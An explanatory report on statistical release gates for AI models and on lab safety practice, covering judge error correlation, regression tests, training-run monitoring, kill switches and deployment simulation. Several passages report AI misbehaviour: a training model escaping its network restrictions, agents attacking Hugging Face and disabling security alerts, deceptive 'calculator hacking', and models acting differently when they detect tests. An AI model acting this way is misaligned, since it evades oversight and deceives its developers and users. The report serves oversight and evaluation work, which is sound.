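Lowering the target to 90% reduces the number of tests needed from 5,182 to 272, but the gate still discards more than two thirds of the good models. Finding tests with different weaknesses is a much better remedy for correlated errors than adding more tests of the same kind. At a correlation of 0.1, a suite of 80 tests can meet the 99% target by requiring 64 passes, and the gate keeps 99% of good models. At a correlation of 0.3, a model must pass all 80 tests to meet the same target, and the gate keeps only 28% of good models.

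All these figures are calculations from assumed error rates, not measurements from a real developer's tests. The model also assumes that every test is equally accurate and that a single hidden factor explains all the shared errors, whereas a real suite may contain several clusters of tests that reuse the same data or probe the same skill. Pollanen describes a way to certify a gate directly from labelled candidates, which avoids these assumptions but needs a lot of data.

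Correlation between tests can also help. Suppose two tests always agree on good models and always disagree on flawed ones. If each test passes half of each group, neither is useful alone, but comparing their results identifies every flawed model. Pollanen's results apply to the more familiar situation in which tests share blind spots.

### Choosing among 500 checkpoints

Pollanen then applies the model to a team with 500 checkpoints from a training sweep. In the team's experience, about 2% of checkpoints are good, or 10 good ones and 490 flawed ones. The team has 12 benchmarks with the same error rates as before and assumes a correlation of 0.2 between them.

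| Gate | Correlation | Good checkpoints kept | Expected false releases | Release precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.2, as assumed | 62% | 0.4 | 94% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.2, as assumed | 86% | 2.3 | 79% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.4 | 69% | 4.3 | 62% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.4 | 86% | 12.8 | 40% |

Even if the team is right about the correlation, no gate reaches 99%. The team could reasonably settle for the 94% that pass-all gives, but it should admit that it has lowered its standard.

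If the correlation is really 0.4, expected false releases under the same pass-all gate rise from 0.4 to 4.3, and nearly four in ten released checkpoints are flawed. The team would see little sign of this in the test results. About 11 checkpoints would pass instead of the expected 7, and the team could easily take that as good news.

The wrong guess about correlation lowers release precision by 32 points, about twice the effect of relaxing the gate from 12 passes to 11. It also makes any plan for a bigger suite unreliable, because a pass-all gate needs 22 tests to reach 99% precision if the correlation is 0.2, and 216 if it is 0.4.

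So the team should measure how correlated the tests' errors are before it argues about r. It needs candidates that it already knows to be good or flawed, and it has to measure the correlation separately among the good ones and the flawed ones. If it mixes the two, tests will appear to share errors because better models do better on most of them.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Many tests now use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. A developer might use several judges and require most of them to approve, which is an r-of-k gate with judges as the tests. Researchers have found that these judges err together discouragingly often.

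*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Questions that are hard for everyone explained only a small part of this gap. The best single judge scored 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

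Kohli turns the average correlation between the judges' errors, c, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Newer models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate at picking the better of two responses, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three are worth 1.4 independent votes. A panel of ten weaker judges, built from five freely downloadable models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and was worth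 3.5 votes.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But when Hossain and colleagues compared leading models, the correlation was about as high between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Mixing strong and weak judges had a larger effect: adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was the most accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, so more independent judges help little if they are often wrong.

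These correlations are calculated from whether each verdict was right or wrong, while Pollanen's ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores behind the verdicts. If the judges followed Pollanen's model, ρ would be higher than the measured correlation, so the 0.2 assumed in the checkpoint example would be optimistic for a suite built from judges like these. A developer also can't put the number of effective votes into Pollanen's formula, because correlation changes the chances for good and flawed candidates by different amounts.

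### When some of the evidence is missing

Pollanen's model assumes that every test produces a result. In practice, tests crash, logs go missing and AI judges return nonsense. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate designed for these conditions. An IT consulting firm uses it to decide whether clients can release new versions of systems that answer questions using private documents. The evaluation sets are small, from tens of questions to a few hundred.

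The AGO gate assigns each question in the evaluation set one of four outcomes: promote, manual review, block or "not evaluable".

- With no results at all, the question is not evaluable.
- A failed check blocks if the client has marked it as blocking, or if it is on a fixed list of critical failures such as leaked personal data.
- Any other failed check that counts leads to manual review.
- If none of these applies, the outcome is promote.

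The gate then combines the results for each question. One blocked question blocks the whole version. If nothing is blocked but some question needs review or has no evidence, the version goes to manual review. If no question has any evidence, the version is instead marked not evaluable.

This makes AGO a pass-all gate across questions, and like any such gate, it becomes harder to pass as the number of questions grows. If a version handled each of 200 questions correctly 98% of the time, independently, it would pass all 200 only about 2% of the time. The rule is tolerable because most failures lead to manual review, where a consultant can see the reasons and let the version through. But a client with a long question list should expect to pay for many reviews.

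The gate also treats a malformed grade as missing. If a judge returns 7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gate records an error and sends the question to a person. Changing the 7 to 1 would record the broken result as a confident pass, and changing it to 0 would record it as a terrible answer.

Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) handle missing evidence differently in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*. They tested an AI data analyst at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, using automatic scorers that can return "unknown". Unknown results don't affect the pass rate, but they lower a second figure, coverage. If 50 answers out of 100 pass, 10 fail and 40 are unknown, the pass rate is 83% and the coverage is 60%. A gate that uses this method needs a minimum for both figures, because otherwise a candidate could qualify when only a handful of easy questions had been scored as pass or fail.

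Thumbtack's results show that an uninformative run can look safe. The faster of two model configurations gave up early on 73% of its runs. It made implausible numerical claims on only 2% of runs, compared with 11% for the slower configuration, partly because it gave so few numbers. Kolli and colleagues therefore check that a run is valid before they score its answers, and the faster configuration failed that check.

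### Deciding from a few dozen cases

Even a complete set of test results can be too small to show whether a new version is worse. If the old version passed 45 of 50 questions and the new one passes 44, the difference could be real or due to chance. The AGO gate calculates the probability of a regression, meaning that the new version is worse by enough to matter.

The gate uses the beta-binomial method and starts by treating every possible pass rate as equally likely. After k passes on n questions, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, a curve that peaks at the observed pass rate and gets narrower as n grows. The gate builds a curve for each category of question, combines the categories by weight, then draws random values for the old and new versions. The regression probability is the share of draws in which the new version is more than 3 percentage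 points worse.

By default, the gate blocks a version if its probability of regression is at least 80%, and sends it to manual review if the probability is at least 50% but below 80%. A stricter setting, called "decision grade", lowers the threshold for manual review to 40%. The figures below are approximate and assume a single category of question.

| Old version passed | New version passed | Regression probability | Decision at the stricter setting |
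|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 43% | Manual review |
| 45 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 66% | Manual review |
| 450 of 500 | 420 of 500 | 92% | Block |

The last two rows have the same pass rates, but 500 questions are enough to justify a block and 50 are not.

Adding more judges per question does not replace testing more questions. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad responses in repeated samples of 100 pairs, with ten judges voting on each pair. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when all 1,000 votes were counted as separate evidence, but in 52% when each pair was counted once. The additional significant results came from counting overlapping opinions as if they were independent.

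Zeloni and colleagues tested the regression calculation on simulated data. Old versions had true pass rates of 80% to 90%, depending on the category. New versions were 5 points worse, unchanged or 5 points better. A naive gate promoted any new version whose observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the old version's. The table compares this gate with AGO's stricter setting over 1,000 simulated trials for each combination.

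| Questions | Worse versions promoted: naive | Worse versions promoted: AGO | Unchanged versions stopped: naive | Unchanged versions stopped: AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 48.6% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 43.7% | 47.3% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 23.8% |

AGO promoted 22.2% to 35.1% of the worse versions, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for the naive gate. But it also held or blocked 23.8% to 48.6% of the unchanged versions, a false alarm rate 4 to 8 percentage points higher than the naive gate's. AGO also promoted slightly fewer of the improved versions.

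Most of AGO's advantage seems to come from being stricter. At the default setting, where manual review starts at 50%, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of worse versions, no better than the naive gate. A naive gate that allowed a drop of 1 point instead of 3 might have done about as well as the stricter setting, but the experiment didn't include one. The regression probability is still useful because it shows reviewers how uncertain the comparison is. Collecting more questions was the only change that reduced both errors. Even with 200 questions, the stricter setting promoted more than a fifth of the versions that were 5 points worse.

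A regression test also can't show that either version is good enough. If each release becomes the standard for the next, five 2-point drops add up to 10 points, even though each is within the 3-point allowance. A gate that uses this test should also compare every candidate with a fixed standard.

### Checking the judge before it can block

Zeloni and colleagues don't let an AI judge block a release until they have validated the judge. In their experiment supporting this rule, two older OpenAI models, the cheap gpt-4.1-nano and the stronger gpt-4o, judged whether the same 1,200 answers were faithful to their source documents.

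Zeloni and colleagues measured the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random faithful answer above a random unfaithful one. The cheap judge scored 0.603 and the stronger one 0.783, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cheap judge consistently gave correctly formatted grades and plausible explanations, so only a comparison with known answers could reveal how little it was detecting. Those answers are also imperfect, because they came from AI annotators that the benchmark's creators had calibrated against people.

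The stronger judge's score also varied by subject, from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on a set of expert questions. A judge that works well for one client may be nearly useless for another. AGO therefore requires a new validation for each client's subject area:

- People label at least 30 answers for a rough check, and 100 or more before the judge can influence serious decisions.
- Good and bad answers each make up at least 30% of the set, which also includes borderline cases.
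- Two people label the answers independently, because a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.
- The judge can only send answers to manual review at first. It may block once even the low end of its confidence interval is good enough.
- Any change to the judge's model, instructions or threshold means repeating the validation.

The minimum of 30 is very low. A set that size might contain only nine bad answers. If the judge catches eight of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 52% to over 99%.

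An LLM judge that agrees closely with people can still mislead a gate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems. In one simulation, the judge's agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is conventionally "almost perfect", but standard tests on the judge's raw scores still found a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. This can happen when the judge's few errors mostly favour one system. For example, a judge that overrates long answers will favour whichever system writes more.

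The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the answers and use it to correct the judge's average. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

If the judge passes 85% of all answers, and on the sample it passes 84% while people pass 76%, the corrected rate is 77%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each version and says researchers should always apply the correction, even when the judge and people seem to agree closely. Researchers also shouldn't adjust the judge using the same sample, because that would hide its errors.

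*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a different correction, based on how often the judge accepts good answers and rejects bad ones:

true rate = (judge's pass rate + share of bad answers rejected − 1) / (share of good answers accepted + share of bad answers rejected − 1)

Measuring those two shares once and reusing them for every new candidate can lead to serious errors. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers from both versions of a model. The judge rejects 70% of the old version's bad answers but only 50% of the new version's, because the new mistakes are more convincing.

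| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 80% | 76% |
| Judge's pass rate | 78% | 80.4% |
| Rate after reusing the old correction | 80% | 84% |

The new version is 4 points worse, looks 2.4 points better on the judge's raw grades, and looks 4 points better after the "correction".

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports a real case in which an LLM judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind. A correction that used separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

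AGO's rule of repeating the validation whenever the judge changes is not enough for a release gate, because the candidate changes every time and may make new kinds of mistakes. People should label some of each candidate's answers before using a judge's grades to decide whether to release it.

### Promote, hold or roll back

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a much simpler gate that leaves out the probabilities. It was used for an AI marketing assistant that a company was developing for release. Each new version of the software answers a bank of test questions and gets five measurements.

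| Measurement | Needed to promote |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | At least 80% |
| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers that cite evidence when they should | At least 80% |
| Response time that 95% of answers beat | Under 15 seconds |

The gate promotes a build that meets all five thresholds. It rolls a build back if any measurement is below 70% of its threshold, and holds it for the engineers if the shortfall is smaller. For cited evidence, where the threshold is 80%, that means a rollback below 56% and a hold from 56% to 80%. The 70% rule doesn't work for response time, where lower is better, so a team copying it would need to set a separate rollback limit for that measurement.

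Using the same 70% for every measurement is also a strange choice for safety. A build that passed only 70% of its safety tests would be held rather than rolled back, because the rollback line is 66.5%. A team that considers some safety tests mandatory should take them out of the average and block the build if any of them fails.

Over four weeks the gate made 38 decisions: 36 promotions, 2 rollbacks and no holds. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the relevant answers cited evidence. Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some measurements removed. Without the evidence measurement, the gate would have promoted both of the builds it rolled back. Removing the safety measurement changed no decisions. The context measurement was 100% in every run. For these 38 runs, a gate with only the evidence threshold would have made the same decisions.

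Maiorano also reports that no promoted build led to a rollback in later runs. This is weak evidence about missed risks, because the later runs used the same gate and would have missed the same problems.

A separate check of 60 individual answers is more informative. The automatic checks had accepted 40 and rejected 20. An AI judge rejected 9 of the 40 accepted answers, for faults that included invented product features and text that broke off early. It also accepted 13 of the 20 rejected answers, mostly ones that were fine but too slow. The judge's kappa with the automatic checks was only 0.13. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since a judge that reads only the text can't measure how long it took to generate. The nine rejections are more worrying because they suggest the gate was passing bad content. But two human reviewers agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.36, so even the human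 verdicts are an uncertain standard.

Maiorano's gate is easier to explain than AGO's, but it ignores sample size. Two of the promotions were based on just 13 tests each. A build with a true success rate of 75% would still reach the 80% threshold about a third of the time on 13 tests, compared with about 9% of the time on 133 tests, the size of the largest question bank. The gate could use its existing hold outcome for any build whose result is too close to the threshold for the number of tests.

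Maiorano's companion paper, *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), tests more directly what a gate misses by giving it builds with known faults. One faulty version had key safety rules deleted from its instructions, and another had a bias in how it sorted support tickets. The gate rejected both versions on both sets of tickets. The deleted rules were easy to catch because the share of answers that complied with policy fell by more than 90 percentage points. The bias was a harder test because it lowered that share by only 8 points on one set and 2 on the other.

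## Placing checks early, from code change to release

The gates described so far mostly apply to a finished version. By then the developer has paid for the training, and its staff may already be using the model. An earlier check makes both errors less harmful, because a false block wastes less work and a fault reaches fewer people and systems before someone finds it.

Suppose a training run uses $200,000 of computing a day for 50 days, and a flaw in one of its tasks lets the model pass by cheating. The model learns to cheat, and the team has to start again once it notices. If a reviewer finds the flaw before the run starts, the team loses no computing. If the team notices on day 10, it loses $2 million, and on day 50 it loses $10 million. False blocks also do more damage later in the process. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a task before the run, the team only has to replace that task, but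 wrongly rejecting the finished model may waste the whole run.

Early checks also cost money. One is worth running when:

b(1 − m)L > K + (1 − b)fF

Here b, m and f are the base rate, miss rate and false-block rate as before, and F is the cost of a false block. L is the loss avoided by finding a fault now instead of later, and K is the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs $50,000, catches 60% of the faults it is designed to find, and wrongly delays 10% of sound runs by a day, with each delay costing $200,000. If the team would otherwise notice the fault on day 10, the check pays for itself when more than about 5.7% of runs have one. If the fault would otherwise stay hidden until the end of the run, the threshold drops to 1.2%. Even a mediocre check can be worthwhile if the faults would otherwise take a long time to show.

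### How timing changed what Facebook's engineers fixed

Timing also affects whether anyone acts on a finding. The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes the use of Infer, a tool that looks for bugs by analysing code without running it. At first the team ran Infer overnight on the whole codebase of Facebook's Android app and passed its findings to the engineers who seemed best placed to fix them, but the engineers fixed almost none. The team then used the same analysis, with the same false-alarm rate, to comment on each change during code review, and engineers fixed more than 70% of what it found.

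An engineer in the middle of a review still remembers the code and is clearly the right person to fix it. A week later, the same engineer has to drop other work and relearn the problem. But the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and the two sets of findings differed. Review comments concern new code, while an overnight report also covers old code that may have run for years without obvious trouble, which engineers could reasonably treat as less urgent. Still, a jump from almost nothing to 70% is too large to put down to those differences alone.

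### One model's path to release

OpenAI's 18 November 2026 account divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage. The table splits those stages further.

| Point in the sequence | What reviewers can learn | What they can't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training environments | Whether tasks reward cheating and whether the computers are secure | How the model will behave |
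| Approval of the run | Whether the safeguards are ready, and what smaller runs showed | Which abilities will appear only at full scale |
| Monitoring during training | How the model misbehaves on training tasks | How it behaves on real work |
| Internal deployment | How it fails on long, real tasks | What the public will do with it |
| Limited release | How it behaves with some outside users | Failures too rare for a small group to meet |
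| General release | How often it fails in ordinary use | Failures that nobody detects or reports |

During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once employees and customers give the model wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and the controls built into the surrounding system.

A model that must clear all six stages faces a pass-all gate. If each stage independently stopped 5% of acceptable models by mistake, about 26% of them would be stopped at one stage or another. That is easier to accept if most of the false blocks come early, when they waste little time and money.

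### Before the run starts

Before a training run there is no model to test, so reviewers examine what will go into the run. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward. Before using major new algorithms in training, the company also assesses how safe they are and how easily people could monitor the result.

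Reviewers can also test the containment. OpenAI runs models in sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can do) and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It then has teams of its strongest models try to escape. This test is limited because the strongest models available before a training run may be weaker than the one the run will produce.

The next step is permission to train. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI admits that it can't easily make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35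 secs* that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

Smaller runs can supply some of the missing evidence. Constellation Research reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while continuing smaller-scale training and evaluation. A hold like this protects the most expensive run while still letting the developer learn something about the next model.

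Anthropic placed a hold even earlier when it delayed pretraining from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026, saying that Anthropic had raised the standard of safety and security it must meet before training a new generation of models, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

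Mathur reports that the company is using the time to move more than 100 technical staff, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. It has set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

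Much of this work is easier before training than after it, because there are no model weights to steal yet and a delayed start wastes no computing. The delay still hurts market position, but Anthropic chose to stop at about the point where stopping does the least damage.

A sceptic could argue that the six-week delay was a small sacrifice. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, progress that used to take 12 months takes six, or about seven and a half with the delay, which is still much faster than before. Investors also seemed unconcerned, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Neither point shows that the safety work is insincere, but outsiders can learn little from a six-week delay unless they can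 also see what Anthropic had to achieve before it started training.

Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or deploy it internally, and he wants regulators to be able to block either step. He doesn't claim that voluntary delays are enough. One company that ignores the standard could put the public at risk even if the others follow it.

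### While the model trains

Once training begins, developers can observe the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. When a problem first appears halfway through, people can trace it back to the training tasks that caused it.

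Business Today reports that OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in several layers. Probes check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full record to decide whether a person should step in.

On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got past its network restrictions and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. The incident led OpenAI to halt training and evaluation for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

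The halt lasted almost 900 times as long as it took for a person to start reviewing the alert. Quick detection reduced the model's time online but couldn't speed up the repair, and the halt affected far more than one run. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, OpenAI says it put itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other labs held themselves to similar standards. The weakness existed before the model found it, so checking the restrictions earlier might have led to a routine repair.

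Alerts also need to be paired with a way to stop the work. OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November, gives every research job an identification number. Each time a job requests output from a model, the system checks that the job still has permission. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can no longer get output, even if the rest of its code keeps running. OpenAI put the check at the model request because research code changes constantly and many teams write it.

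If Control Room itself fails, it denies every request. OpenAI accepts false blocks during an outage so that a broken safeguard doesn't let a dangerous job continue. This is sensible for frontier research if outages are rare and short. It is harder to judge whether the stop orders are usually justified. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it uses the system or how many stops followed false alerts.

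Outside evaluators are also starting to look at models at this stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Another firm, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. These evaluators may find a problem while OpenAI can still change the training, whereas outsiders who first see a model just before release can only recommend blocking it or letting it through.

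### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Training tasks differ from real use, and a developer would like to know how a model will behave with people before any people use it. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, after removing identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message, delete the rest, and have the new model write the next reply.
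3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Settle on a way to grade each known kind, then count how often it appears. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

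The researchers compared these forecasts with OpenAI's challenging prompts, a test made of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7, about the rate expected by chance.

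They also compared the forecasts with a simple baseline that assumes the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. The table shows how often simulation came closer than this baseline to the true rate for GPT-5.4.

| Simulation compared with | All categories | Rate changed by less than 1.5 times | Rate changed by 1.5 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 6 of 9 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
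| The last model's rates | 11 of 20 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 11 |

Overall, simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction, and they report that the data didn't support it. OpenAI emphasises the last column because large changes matter most to a release decision, which is true, but the comparison there favours simulation. The column includes only cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that much in every one. Reviewers at a gate don't know in advance which cases those will be.

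The researchers froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results. However, the forecasts used an update to the method that the team made after the model came out, so a reviewer would not have had exactly these forecasts before release.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. A gate with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed the model based on the forecast, even though the true rate was more than three times the limit. A gate that uses these forecasts needs a wide margin, or a second source of evidence for serious risks.

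Most of the large errors seem fixable. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. An accurate simulation would have reproduced the model's real behaviour, but this one often didn't, so the errors came from the simulated environment, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect they ran the model through different software from the live product, and say they have since corrected this.

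Simulation can also find problems that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that searching simulated replies would have revealed it before release. This is only one success, on a problem that was easy to find because it was fairly common, but it was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in those releases.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. To find such rare failures, developers still need tests that deliberately provoke the worst behaviour.

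Replayed conversations have the advantage of not looking like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% to 100% of records from standard tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, which can cause a missed risk, but it may also behave worse. In a later study, OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests. A gate that relied on those tests might have blocked a model for behaviour that users would rarely see.

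Simulating agents is harder because they edit files and use other software. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, then asked another model to tell each real session from its simulated counterpart. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitator could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool use. OpenAI used this method to examine GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, and the model looked more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

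Outside researchers can do a weaker version of this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. They are useful as a rough independent check, but too inaccurate to settle a close release decision.

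### Inside the company

ITHome notes that during internal deployment, a model may get access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. This access raises the risk but also improves the quality of the evidence. In one case OpenAI describes, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications as well and disabled security alerts, a misunderstanding few test writers would have anticipated.

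Some failures appear only over time. When OpenAI paused access to the long-running model that had misbehaved in limited internal use, it found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. OpenAI trained the model to remember them better and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action alone. As part of redeployment, it tested the monitor by replaying some of the earlier sessions. Internal use had exposed these problems before the public could use the model.

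Internal use can also miss risks. OpenAI's researchers don't ask for the same things as its customers, and when a safeguard blocks an action, no one sees what the model would have done next.

Anthropic is adding a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier of capability and using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The concern is that AI systems could build their own successors without human oversight, which Amodei says they can't do yet but may be able to do soon. Once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use, employees can use it during the wait for safety, security and alignment work, which a broader pause would delay.

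Fourteen days may be too short to reveal much. If a serious failure appears on average once in every 30 days of internal use, the chance of seeing it at least once is 37% in 14 days, 86% in 60 days and 95% in 90 days. Amodei proposes that legislation set a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment and says it may extend it. A longer wait also delays models that have no problems, so it is worthwhile only if people use the time to look for problems.

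### Limited and general release

Blocking a model is expensive once it is ready for outside users. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An early warning can at least give a developer time to prepare. While still unsure, OpenAI said that the original Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, then gathered more evidence. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

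A limited release lets a developer observe outside users while only a small group has the model and it can still be withdrawn. However, a small trial can miss rare failures. If 1,000 people have 20 conversations each, a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations has an 18% chance of occurring at least once. The developer also has to look for the right problems, as the limited trial of the GPT-4o update showed.

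After general release, small samples are no longer a problem. In 10 million conversations, the same failure would occur about 100 times, which is enough to estimate its rate well, but by then it would have affected about 100 users.

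## Who decides when the evidence is unclear

Reviewers often run out of time or evidence before they know whether a candidate is acceptable, so a gate needs a default rule for these cases. The candidate can proceed, wait, or proceed with restrictions, such as fewer users or no internet access. If a team doesn't write a rule, the default is to proceed, because a training run continues unless someone stops it.

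Companies' safety promises can leave open what to do when tests are inconclusive. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a kind of promise that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published by then. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and it will delay the model if it needs time to prepare them. These promises settle what to do only once the developer knows that the model has the capability.

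Two products can use the same monitor but have different default responses when it flags something. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside programmers, covers several ways of connecting software to the company's models. With some, OpenAI's system can recognise that a request continues a suspicious conversation and block it. With others, the system can alert the customer but doesn't stop the conversation automatically. A false alarm that triggers a block interrupts a legitimate customer, while a real problem that triggers only an alert continues until the customer reacts.

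### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a strict default for its own research in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its layered monitors check for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting any. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the system pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

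Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the two 30-minute limits are separate. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour between detection and the pause, even if everyone meets the targets.

In a hypothetical example, the monitors raise 100 of these alerts, of which 10 are real. Within 30 minutes, the staff rule out 60 of the 90 false alarms and confirm 6 of the 10 real problems. The default then applies to the 34 unresolved alerts, of which 30 are false and 4 are real.

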